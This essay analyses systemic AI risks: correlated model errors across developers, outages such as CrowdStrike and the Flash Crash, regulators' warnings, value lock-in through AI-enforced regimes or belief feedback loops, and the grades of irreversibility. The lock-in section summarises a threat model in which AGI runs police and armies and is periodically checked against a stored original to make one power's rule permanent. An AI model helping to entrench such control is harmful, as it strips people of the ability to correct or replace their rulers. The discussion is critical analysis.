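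Models from different developers may make the same mistakes for several reasons. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models can learn the same misconceptions. Developers also copy one another's methods and sometimes train on the output of one another's models. As models improve, they make fewer of the careless mistakes that differ from model to model, and most of their remaining mistakes are on hard questions with a plausible wrong answer.

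Some of the overlap comes from faults in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose official answer was B, but every model answered D. Suppose 10 questions in a test of 1,000 have the wrong official answer. They would account for 5% of the errors of a model that makes 200, but a third of the errors of one that makes 30. More accurate models would then seem to make more similar errors even if they shared no real weakness.

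The evidence for shared failures is mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with three Claude models more often than chance predicts, but the result for the strongest of the three, Opus 4.7, was based on only 12 questions and was not statistically significant. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the weaker models' scores on 62 tasks rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.90, while the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that grade other models' answers, found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies but only 0.07 between leading models and freely downloadable ones. A buyer who wants independent judgement may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of model than from adding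 another market leader.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much overlap between models' errors counts as excessive depends on the baseline. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and their errors are related only through the difficulty of the questions. If all the questions are equally hard, both models should be wrong on about 4 of the same questions. If all the errors fall on 25 hard questions, that number rises to about 16. The baseline matters for explaining the overlap, but it doesn't change the harm when a hospital's main and backup systems both miss a diagnosis.

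### How long crashes and outages lasted

There is no well-documented case of many institutions failing at once because a shared language model gave them all the same wrong answer. The closest cases involve shared software, or automated systems that reacted to one another.

| Event | Fault stopped after | Most users recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | a few minutes | about 20 minutes |
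| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 78 minutes | about 6 days |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | under 3 hours | about 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | not published | more than 24 hours |

The Flash Crash is the only one of these with a clear reinforcing feedback loop. US regulators later reported that a fund company had used an algorithm to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes. The futures exchange's safety mechanism then paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices recovered. The exchanges later cancelled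 trades made at the most extreme prices.

CrowdStrike sells security software to many large organisations. In July 2024 its update crashed Windows computers, more than 8 million of them according to *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026). The company soon withdrew the update, but computers that couldn't start couldn't receive the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. Canadian regulators cited in InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* put the losses at about $5.4 billion.

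In the 2025 outages, too, fixing the fault did not immediately restore service. Amazon's outage began with an error in the automated system that directs other programs to one of its databases. After Amazon fixed the error, the services that relied on the database still had to work through a backlog. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had an outage when a data file for its machine-learning bot detector grew past a fixed limit and crashed the software that read it.

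Outages have continued in 2026. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 major ones at four cloud companies by 10 November, including three at Microsoft's Azure that lasted about 12, 20 and 22 hours. Two days later Microsoft's email and meeting services failed worldwide, which prevented British police from receiving crime reports online and halted a European bond repurchase. According to *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands* (2026), the failure also affected the links between Microsoft's services and the AI services of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some companies in Japan seem to have gone back to fax machines, as Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage took down Outlook, Teams* reports.

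All of these failures were sudden, and nearly everyone recovered within days. They were not tipping points in themselves, because the systems returned to their earlier state once the cause was gone. But customers also returned to the same suppliers. After the November outage, some analysts doubted that such incidents would push customers to rivals, because replacing software that people use all day is expensive.

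### The case for sharing a supplier

Concentration can also make systems safer. A supplier with thousands of customers can afford specialists that a single hospital could not, and it hears about faults sooner because more people run into them. It can fix a fault once for everyone, while 100 hospitals with separate systems might each have to find the same fault.

Suppose sharing a supplier cuts each hospital's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, but every remaining failure hits all 100 hospitals. The average number of hospital failures falls from 1 a year to 0.1. If harm is proportional to that number, the shared supplier is ten times safer. But if harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail together, average harm is about 2 units a year with separate systems and 10 with the shared one. The better choice depends on how well the hospitals that still work can cover for those that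 don't.

Customers who share a supplier don't all have to receive each update at the same time. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8 million computers that crashed, only about 80,000 would have crashed. The company later said it would release such updates in stages. An AI company can also release a new version of a model in stages, and keep the old one running so that customers can switch back.

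Staged releases work best for faults that show up quickly. Microsoft traced its November outage to an earlier capacity upgrade whose flaw appeared only after a later change to the network. A model that misjudges a rare kind of loan may look reliable until the loans default, and by then every lender that uses it holds the same kind of bad loans. Fast repairs in the past are weak evidence that faults like this will be fixed quickly, because repair can't begin until someone notices them.

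Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers were partly spared in November. This is weak evidence against concentration, because a failure at one company's own servers rarely makes the news. A fair test would compare shared services with companies' own servers over several years, measuring the total hours of service users lose and the largest number who lose it at once.

### What financial regulators say

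Finance has the best data on how far institutions share AI suppliers. In a survey of 196 British firms, the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of reported relationships with such providers, and the equivalent figure for cloud computing was 79%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gave 44% for models and 73% for cloud. But the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, so part of the rise may not be real, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

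Many firms use more than one supplier. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of the firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. A second supplier protects a firm from an outage at the first, as long as the firm can switch and the two don't depend on the same cloud provider. It gives less protection against errors that the two suppliers' models share.

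The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that advances in AI are contributing to "deeper interconnections across the financial system through common technologies and providers". It also judges that the British banking system has been resilient. Earlier in the year, the Bank was testing whether AI systems could amplify sell-offs by trading alike, known as herding, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this industry group, which the Bank convenes, noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could make firms fail together even if their models differ.

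The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has similar concerns. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, its financial counsellor, Tobias Adrian (2026), wrote in July that inaction "could make future instability faster, more correlated, and harder to manage". He also thinks that early, collective action could let AI strengthen the financial system. An article on interest.co.nz cites IMF analysis showing that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones. The article suggests that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors and more from many AI systems reacting to the same news. This was partly how the 2010 crash happened, as traders' different programs responded to the same prices and volumes.

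In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, identified dependence on a few AI suppliers as a key vulnerability. In 2025 it reported that this dependence was particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems are opaque and keep changing. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, stressed that financial firms need strong recovery plans and resilient technology suppliers (FSB, 2026). The FSB published its final guidance on AI that October. The draft had covered supplier concentration and business continuity (Orrick, 2026). CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* describes the main changes in the final version as stricter advice on supervising AI agents.

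These warnings and recommendations don't include estimates of how likely a shared AI failure is or how much it would cost. The lack of data that the FSB complained about helps explain why.

### When an outage becomes a trigger

An outage can cause lasting damage if it sets off a process that continues after the outage ends. In the bank example from an earlier section, a depositor should withdraw if she expects more than 60 others to do so. Suppose a bank's systems go down for a day and customers can't reach their money. The bank is still sound, but customers may queue to withdraw the next morning because they expect others to. In a speech that the Bank of England published in May 2026, Liz Oakes described how an outage could stop a firm from making payments it owes, and how the loss of confidence could lead customers to withdraw money.

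In the newspaper equation, dx/dt = c + x − x³, how long an outage the newspaper can survive depends on its support, c, beforehand. Suppose an outage lowers c by 0.7 until service returns. If support was 0 beforehand, health takes about 2.4 units of time to fall from 1 to the boundary at 0, so the newspaper recovers from any shorter outage. If support had already declined to −0.3, health falls from 0.79 to the boundary at 0.34 in about 0.7 units. If the supplier restores service to both newspapers after one unit, the healthy one recovers, but the weakened one falls into the bad state and stays there.

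For a real institution, much of the difference depends on whether people can still do the work themselves. The companies in Japan could switch to fax machines because they still had them and knew how to use them. A hospital whose staff can no longer work without the system can hold out for less time, so an outage that was harmless five years ago could now be dangerous. A planned outage would reveal the change. In the British survey, many firms rated their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

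## Value lock-in in theory, simulation and chat records

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or one regime becomes very hard to displace for a long time. It can last because the people who benefit from it have the means to protect it, whereas cloud outages end within hours or days, partly because everyone affected wants them to end. AI could lead to lock-in by two routes. A government or another powerful group could use AI to make its rule durable. Lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it, if AI models learn beliefs from people, people learn them back from the models, and alternatives gradually disappear.

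### Rule without successors

The philosopher William MacAskill brought value lock-in to a wide audience with his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which compares society to molten glass that will at some point set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, identifies three contentious claims behind the comparison: that society is malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that rigidity tends to follow an early malleable period.

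MacAskill supports the last claim with Chinese history. A Happier World, a group that makes videos based on the book, describes the Warring States era as a time of many philosophical experiments. The state of Qin, which followed the strict laws and harsh punishments of the Legalist school, ended that era by conquering its rivals in 221 BC. Its dynasty collapsed about 15 years later. The Han dynasty then adopted Confucianism, which remained the official philosophy for most of the period until the empire fell in 1912. So values can last two thousand years without AI, but a stronger army and tighter control did not keep the Legalists in power.

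*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) quotes a book's account of rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. These cases are good evidence that rulers want to entrench their values but weaker evidence that they can, since Mary's restoration of Catholicism ended with her death because her successor disagreed with her.

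Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could remove this weakness. MacAskill's essay summarises how a power that already dominates the world could fix a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
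2. It puts the AGI in charge of police and armed forces made up of AI systems and robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the AIs now in charge still have the same goal.

Such a regime would never need a new leader. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

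Keeping several digital copies can preserve information far longer than keeping one. If a stored copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, a single copy has an even chance of lasting 69 years. Suppose the regime instead keeps five copies, compares them every year and repairs any that differ from the majority. It then loses the original only if at least three are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000, so the original has an even chance of lasting roughly 70,000 years. This assumes that the copies become corrupted independently. A 0.1% yearly chance of sabotage corrupting all five would cut the figure to about 700 years.

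Preserving a goal isn't enough to preserve a regime. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change. Software never dies, but it "consistently rots". He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one power taking over the world quickly and keeping its values stable, which he doubts will happen.

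Reloading the original is a partial answer, because this regime could consult it, whereas a firm cannot consult its dead founders. But the original's training would cover only the world as it was then. Before it could rule on a new question, someone would have to explain what had changed, possibly one of the AIs it was supposed to check.

### Turning ten years of power into a thousand

MacAskill thinks a regime could start without all this technology. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The feedback is reinforcing because a government in power can develop further means of staying there, and the point of no return could come long before anyone could build an AI-enforced constitution.

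Whether the feedback is strong enough depends on how fast the risk of losing power declines. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of never falling is about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10% in each of these lengthening periods, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it eventually falls. With a constant risk of 1% a year, it has a 50% chance of lasting 69 years. MacAskill gives no estimate of how the risk would change. Historians could check whether long-lived past regimes became less likely to fall as they aged.

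Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's mechanism requires AI that can police and fight without people. It also requires a reliable way to give an AI a complicated goal, since an AI that drifted from its instructions couldn't be relied on to uphold a constitution. The mechanism works best if one power dominates the world, although MacAskill argues that two countries could bind themselves with an AI-enforced treaty if each could inspect the other's systems. MacAskill's historical evidence doesn't depend on these capabilities, but his forecast that lasting effects are likely soon assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would drive explosive technological progress.

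Less capable AI would still help a regime watch its citizens, but people would keep the leverage that gradual disempowerment would take away.

### How beliefs could circulate

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how beliefs circulate between people and a single AI. Each person tries to estimate the same unknown number by repeatedly taking imperfect measurements. The AI collects everyone's current estimates, combines them according to each person's confidence, and announces the result. People then combine the announcement with their own measurements.

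People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. The AI also treats their opinions as independent evidence, although its earlier answers influenced them. Both therefore count the same evidence again in every round, and their confidence grows without new information.

Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person's estimate and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With N − 1 people and one AI, each trip from people to AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

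(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is below 1, the recycled confidence fades, and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements accumulate only at a steady rate. The errors in the early estimates then outweigh everything learned later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth.

With 100 people, trust of 0.08 in each direction gives 0.64, and trust of 0.12 gives 1.44. People who trust the AI only an eighth as much as themselves could therefore lock in a false belief, which is why Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak. It is weak only because the AI adds up the confidence of 100 people. If the AI gave their combined opinions the weight of one person's, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge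 that people tend to scale down their trust as groups grow.

Lock-in is irreversible by the paper's definition, but the false belief in the model lasts only while trust stays high enough. The following calculation uses the paper's equations but is not in the paper. If trust falls from 0.12 to 0.08 after 20 round trips, the recycled confidence shrinks back to its starting size in about 16 more round trips, and new measurements then pull everyone towards the truth. The model therefore has a threshold and a reinforcing feedback but no hysteresis. In practice, though, people who are very confident and see everyone else agreeing have little reason to lower their trust.

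### Simulated debates and a year of chats

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the numbers with opinions. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, simulate 100 people with views on a contested topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary, and each simulated person then revised their view. A larger model scored every opinion from 0 to 1.

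On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. In the debate about the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two clusters, but after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs. However, the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, nobody received any new evidence, and one model played every part. The simulation shows that such a loop can eliminate disagreement, but not that real people would behave this way.

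The researchers looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website offering access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts mentioned in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped into broader clusters. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from people's messages and found the smallest cluster containing both. Scores range from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a cluster holding 1% of the tree, the score would be 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

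Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a new version of a model. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data, and most of their other measures showed the same result.

The effect was small within individual users. Among a few hundred of the heaviest users, each new version was associated with lower diversity on all six measures after adjustment for calendar time, language and other factors, but only two results were statistically significant. On those two measures, diversity fell by about 0.1 per version, roughly a seventh of the ordinary unexplained variation in a user's score.

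A drop could have many causes other than recycled beliefs. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people use it more for those. The mix of people using the website may also change. Qiu and colleagues did not observe whether the new versions had learned from earlier users' chats, so they used the date of the switch as a proxy. They say they are not certain why the drops occurred and treat the results as early evidence.

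What people type is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, since someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have the same religious views as before. And the drops followed an abrupt change from outside, so they are not evidence of a tipping point.

### One AI for everyone, or several local ones

How an AI gathers opinions can distort what people believe, even if they trust it only moderately. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied this with a model in which each person starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly averages the views of the people they listen to. Two of the four researchers also worked on the model of knowledge collapse.

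People in the model listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's information has influence out of proportion to the group's size. The model then adds an AI that averages everyone's current views, blends that average with its own previous answer and gives the result to everyone.

Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. The majority's information should have 67% of the influence, but without AI it gets 76%. The table shows the majority's share when an AI weights both groups in proportion to their size, calculated from the paper's equations. The fast AI keeps 10% of its previous answer in each round, and the slow one keeps 95%.

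| Weight people give the AI | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 71% | 68% |
| 5% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 80% | 70% |

When both groups use the AI equally, it helps at either speed. When mainly the minority uses it, the fast AI makes things worse than having no AI. Listening to one another had protected the minority's information, but its members now listen mostly to an AI that tracks current opinion, which already leans towards the majority. The slow AI does better because it stays closer to its first answer, which reflects what people knew before they influenced one another.

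Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates faster than a critical speed, almost no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across a broad range of social networks and patterns of use. Below that speed, some choices do. The threshold concerns whether a designer who doesn't know the network can find safe weights. People's eventual beliefs change smoothly with the speed, so crossing the threshold does not tip society into a different state.

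They also compared a single global AI with local sources, such as a specialised model or a local newspaper. This version has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Local sources that learn from the informed group improve beliefs on both topics. Replacing them with one global AI makes beliefs worse on at least one topic, because the AI gives each group the same weight on both topics and so can't favour the informed group on each. The local sources' advantage depends on their learning from the people who know the topic.

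People in this model always end up agreeing, even without AI, so the model can show whose information shapes their agreement but not whether AI reduces the variety of opinion.

### Writing with AI

Several experiments that Qiu and colleagues cite test whether AI makes people's writing or opinions more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, and with a model trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were more alike, mainly because of the text the model contributed. The sentences people wrote themselves were just as varied. Barrett Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had ideas more like one another's, but each person's own ideas were no less varied.

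AI writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues gave people an assistant that favoured one side of a debate about whether social media is good for society. Participants' posts moved towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey.

The similarity in the essays would probably disappear if people stopped using the model, since their own writing had not changed. Changed opinions could last longer, but participants were surveyed too soon after the task to tell. Assistants with opposite slants would push people apart, so opinions would converge only if widely used models leaned the same way. None of these experiments trained a new model on the participants' altered views, so they tested how models influence people but not the rest of the feedback loop, in which those people influence later models.

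### Which replies work against which route

Competition between AI companies could weaken the circulation of beliefs, depending on how people use the models. In the example with 100 people and trust of 0.12, the multiplier falls from 1.44 to 0.72 if half the people use one AI, half use another, and each AI learns only from its own users. New evidence then outweighs the circulating beliefs again. But if everyone consults both AIs and trusts each as much as before, the multiplier doubles from 1.44 to 2.88. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case of several global AIs to future work. Real competitors' models also share many errors, so they may not supply independent views.

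Competition between products does little against a regime that can ban the products it dislikes. Rivalry between states is what matters there, and MacAskill counts it among the main historical sources of change. That rivalry would no longer bring change if one power became dominant, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no regime could be conquered.

Retraining helps when it adds independent evidence, such as measurements or court records, and does harm when it mostly adds opinions that earlier versions shaped. The result on fast updating comes from a model in which nobody learns anything new after the start, so retraining can only recycle opinion. In a changing world, frequent retraining lets an AI learn about new events and changed opinions, while a slowly updated one would pass on outdated information. Retraining offers no protection against an entrenched regime, which would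 control the retraining and could check each new version against the original.

Personalised AI might preserve variety by learning from each user separately. Qiu and colleagues argue that this only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their equations are more favourable to personalisation. With one person and one AI, N − 1 is 1, so the multiplier at a trust of 0.12 is only about 0.014. Lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. An assistant that knows its user well might earn that much trust, but different people could still lock in different beliefs. As a defence against a regime, personalisation could backfire, because the regime could use it to tailor propaganda to each citizen.

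The best evidence against the claim that AI can already make a government permanent is that many strongly controlled regimes have fallen. Rulers died, successors changed course, soldiers changed sides and foreign armies invaded. This history is much weaker evidence about a regime with AGI, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would remove several of these causes. The regime would still face foreign rivals, unless one power dominated, and could still make mistakes, though MacAskill expects advanced AI to make them rarer. Fallen regimes are also weak evidence about whether beliefs can become locked in, because beliefs can circulate without a ruler. A closer parallel is a widely held false belief that people eventually abandoned, such as the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth. New observations helped to overturn it, and in Qiu and colleagues' model they would also help to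 overturn false beliefs as long as trust stayed below the threshold.

Efforts to prevent lock-in may also risk causing it. MacAskill's book proposes a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, and limits on how dominant any one country can become. Hanson replies that a central authority strong enough to enforce this could itself freeze values in place. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

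### How long lock-in has to last

There is no agreed minimum for how long something must last to count as locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply, even if the feature itself keeps changing. MacAskill adopts this definition and accepts that it has no sharp threshold. To count for his argument, an effect should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future. Holden Karnofsky has written about societies that could stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls lock-in a weak point of his own case and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

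Two thousand years of Confucian government would not qualify as lock-in by these standards. A more practical minimum is that a regime outlasts its founders and several generations of successors, which takes at least a century. Before then, a locked-in regime looks the same as one with a long-lived leader.

The available data fall far short of that. The WildChat records cover one year, and the simulation's 200 rounds don't correspond to any length of real time. No regime has yet given AI control of its police and army.

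Even ten years of good records would reveal little about whether AI policing could keep governments in power for centuries. Suppose 100 countries adopted it and none of their governments fell in that time. Those 1,000 country-years would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a 0.3% annual risk of falling. At that rate, half of the governments would fall within about 230 years. A government has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if its annual risk is at most about 0.07%. To show that the risk was that low, all 100 governments would have to survive for about 43 years, and the 1,000-year projection would still assume that the risk stayed the same afterwards.

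## Irreversible harms and harms that are only costly to reverse

Opponents of a regime that has lasted ten years may have no way to remove it, or they may have a way that demands more sacrifice than they will accept. People tend to call both situations irreversible. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, and that the idea remains poorly defined. The word can mean that a step closes off choices people may want later, or that the thing lost was unique. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found that environmental researchers use the term to make value judgements as well as to describe. A writer who calls a harm irreversible is often urging people to prevent it.

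### Four grades

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. Where a harm falls depends on how long its effects last, what undoing it costs and whether a substitute would do. For harms from AI, four grades are enough:

1. Irreversible: no available action can restore the old state.
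2. Hysteresis: people can restore it, but only by a different or longer path than the one that led away from it.
3. Too expensive: people know how to restore it, but nobody who could pay thinks it is worth the price.
4. Deadlock: restoring it is worth the price to everyone together, but the people who would have to act can't coordinate.

A local newspaper can suffer all four of these problems. If a fire destroys the only copies of its archive, the loss is irreversible. If it needs more support to recover than it needed to stay healthy, it shows hysteresis. If a rich resident could rebuild the newsroom but would rather spend the money on something else, recovery is too expensive. If a thousand readers would each pay $50 as long as the others did, but nobody wants to go first, they are in a deadlock.

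Hysteresis and strict irreversibility depend on how the damaged system works, while price and deadlock depend on what people value and how they organise, so a subsidy, a law or an invention can change them. The grades can also overlap, since hysteresis makes the path to recovery longer and therefore usually more expensive.

### What writers on AI call irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", and *The enrichment paradox* calls the loss of skill practically irreversible. Both qualifiers suggest that these losses could be reversed. In *The enrichment paradox*, skill returns if everyone stops delegating to AI, but each person does better by continuing to delegate, so nobody stops and the loss persists.

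A trader who buys $500 million of assets with a single keystroke can usually sell them again. If the price has moved 2% against her, undoing the trade costs about $10 million. Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did after the Flash Crash. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, nevertheless describes such a keystroke as "pure irreversibility". The trade is irreversible only through its knock-on effects, for instance if the loss bankrupts a firm and its staff scatter. *Metis AI* stresses such effects, but they are not certain to follow from a keystroke.

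In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, users could undo a supposedly irreversible belief by trusting the AI less, but one doubter among 100 users changes almost nothing, so this too is a deadlock. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) is more careful, ranking 11 types of harm by irreversibility. Ecological harm ranks first, and legal or political harm ranks eighth because redress "can partially reverse the harm".

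The loss of influence is the hardest of these harms to classify. If AI systems ran the police and the army, citizens couldn't take power back, but whoever controlled the systems could still return it. Anyone who calls a harm irreversible should therefore specify who would be unable to reverse it.

A claim that a harm is irreversible should also explain why recovery would remain impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, rejects treating a failure to recover by a chosen date as proof that the harm is permanent. A study that measures whether a society has recovered after 20 years should report only that result.

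### A dependence that gets dearer to undo

Suppose ten hospitals have handed a task to AI. Rebuilding the human team would cost $10 million now, and 20% more each year as experienced staff retire and training material goes out of date. The rebuilt team would be worth $60 million to the hospitals combined, no matter when they rebuilt it.

| Years from now | Cost of undoing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
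| 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| 9 | 51.6 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 61.9 | −1.9 |
| 12 | 89.2 | −29.2 |

Undoing the dependence stops being worthwhile after about 9.8 years, but the cost of doing so has no tipping point. It grows at the same rate throughout, and the hospitals could rebuild the team in year 10 by the same means as in year 9.

Rebuilding can also become worthwhile again. If somebody invents a training simulator that halves the cost, rebuilding in year 12 costs about 45 and stays worthwhile until about year 13.6. A long outage could have the same effect by raising the value the hospitals place on the team. If it convinced them that the team was worth 100, they would pay 89 for it in year 12.

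Now suppose that the benefit of 60 is split equally, so that each hospital gets 6 from a shared team whoever pays for it. No hospital would pay 10 alone, even today, but if they shared the cost, each would pay 1 and gain a net 5. For the first 9.8 years, the harm therefore continues because the hospitals have not agreed to share the cost. After that, fixing it costs more than it is worth. The two periods look the same from outside because nobody acts in either, but an agreement among the hospitals would solve the problem in year 5 and would not in year 12.

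### Ozone, cod, languages and keyboards

Intuition is a poor judge of which losses are permanent, and history gives some chances to check it.

In 1985 British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light, was thinning sharply over Antarctica each spring. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons, long-lived chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. A country that gave them up alone would have borne the cost without restoring the ozone above it, so countries were deadlocked. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended the deadlock, and every country has since ratified it.

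The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment, co-sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066, 79 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* gives the 2070s. Chlorofluorocarbons stay in the atmosphere for decades before they break down, and nobody has a practical way to remove them. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research warning that space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial feedstock could delay recovery by up to a decade. The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026), while NASA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years and attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex.

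The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador also took decades to recover. Canada closed the northern cod fishery in 1992. According to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026), 30,000 people lost their jobs, and the moratorium did not fully end until 2024. In June 2026 the government placed the stock in its "healthy zone" for the first time since the closure and raised the annual quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026). A 30-year cutoff for recovery would have classified the collapse as permanent.

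How far the cod have recovered depends on what counts as restored. In *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), Oceana Canada accuses the government of shifting its benchmarks and playing down the shortage of older fish. The new quota is only about 22% of the 1988 limit of 266,000 tonnes. Two neighbouring cod stocks have not recovered. Northern Gulf cod remain in the government's "critical zone". Fagan (2026) reports in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* that preliminary data put the stock off Newfoundland's south coast near its lowest level ever, with no sign of recovery, and that species which prefer warmer water have begun to spawn there. If the sea has changed, less fishing may not be enough to bring the cod back.

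The last fluent speaker of Ubykh, a language of the Caucasus, died in Turkey in 1992. A language that disappears without any record is a clear case of irreversible loss, because no amount of money can recover its words, but linguists had recorded Ubykh at length. Hebrew had almost no native speakers for well over a thousand years before its revival began in the 1880s, and millions of people now speak it from birth. It had a large literature and a community that still prayed and wrote in it. Cornish had less to build on. It lost its last native speakers around 1800, and although a revival began in about 1904, only some hundreds of people speak it fluently today. With enough families willing to raise children in it, some form of Ubykh might also return, though not exactly the language its last speakers knew. Its loss is therefore closer to too expensive to reverse than to irreversible. Whether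 a lost language can return depends on whether somebody kept good records and whether a community wants it back, and the same is likely to be true of professional skills.

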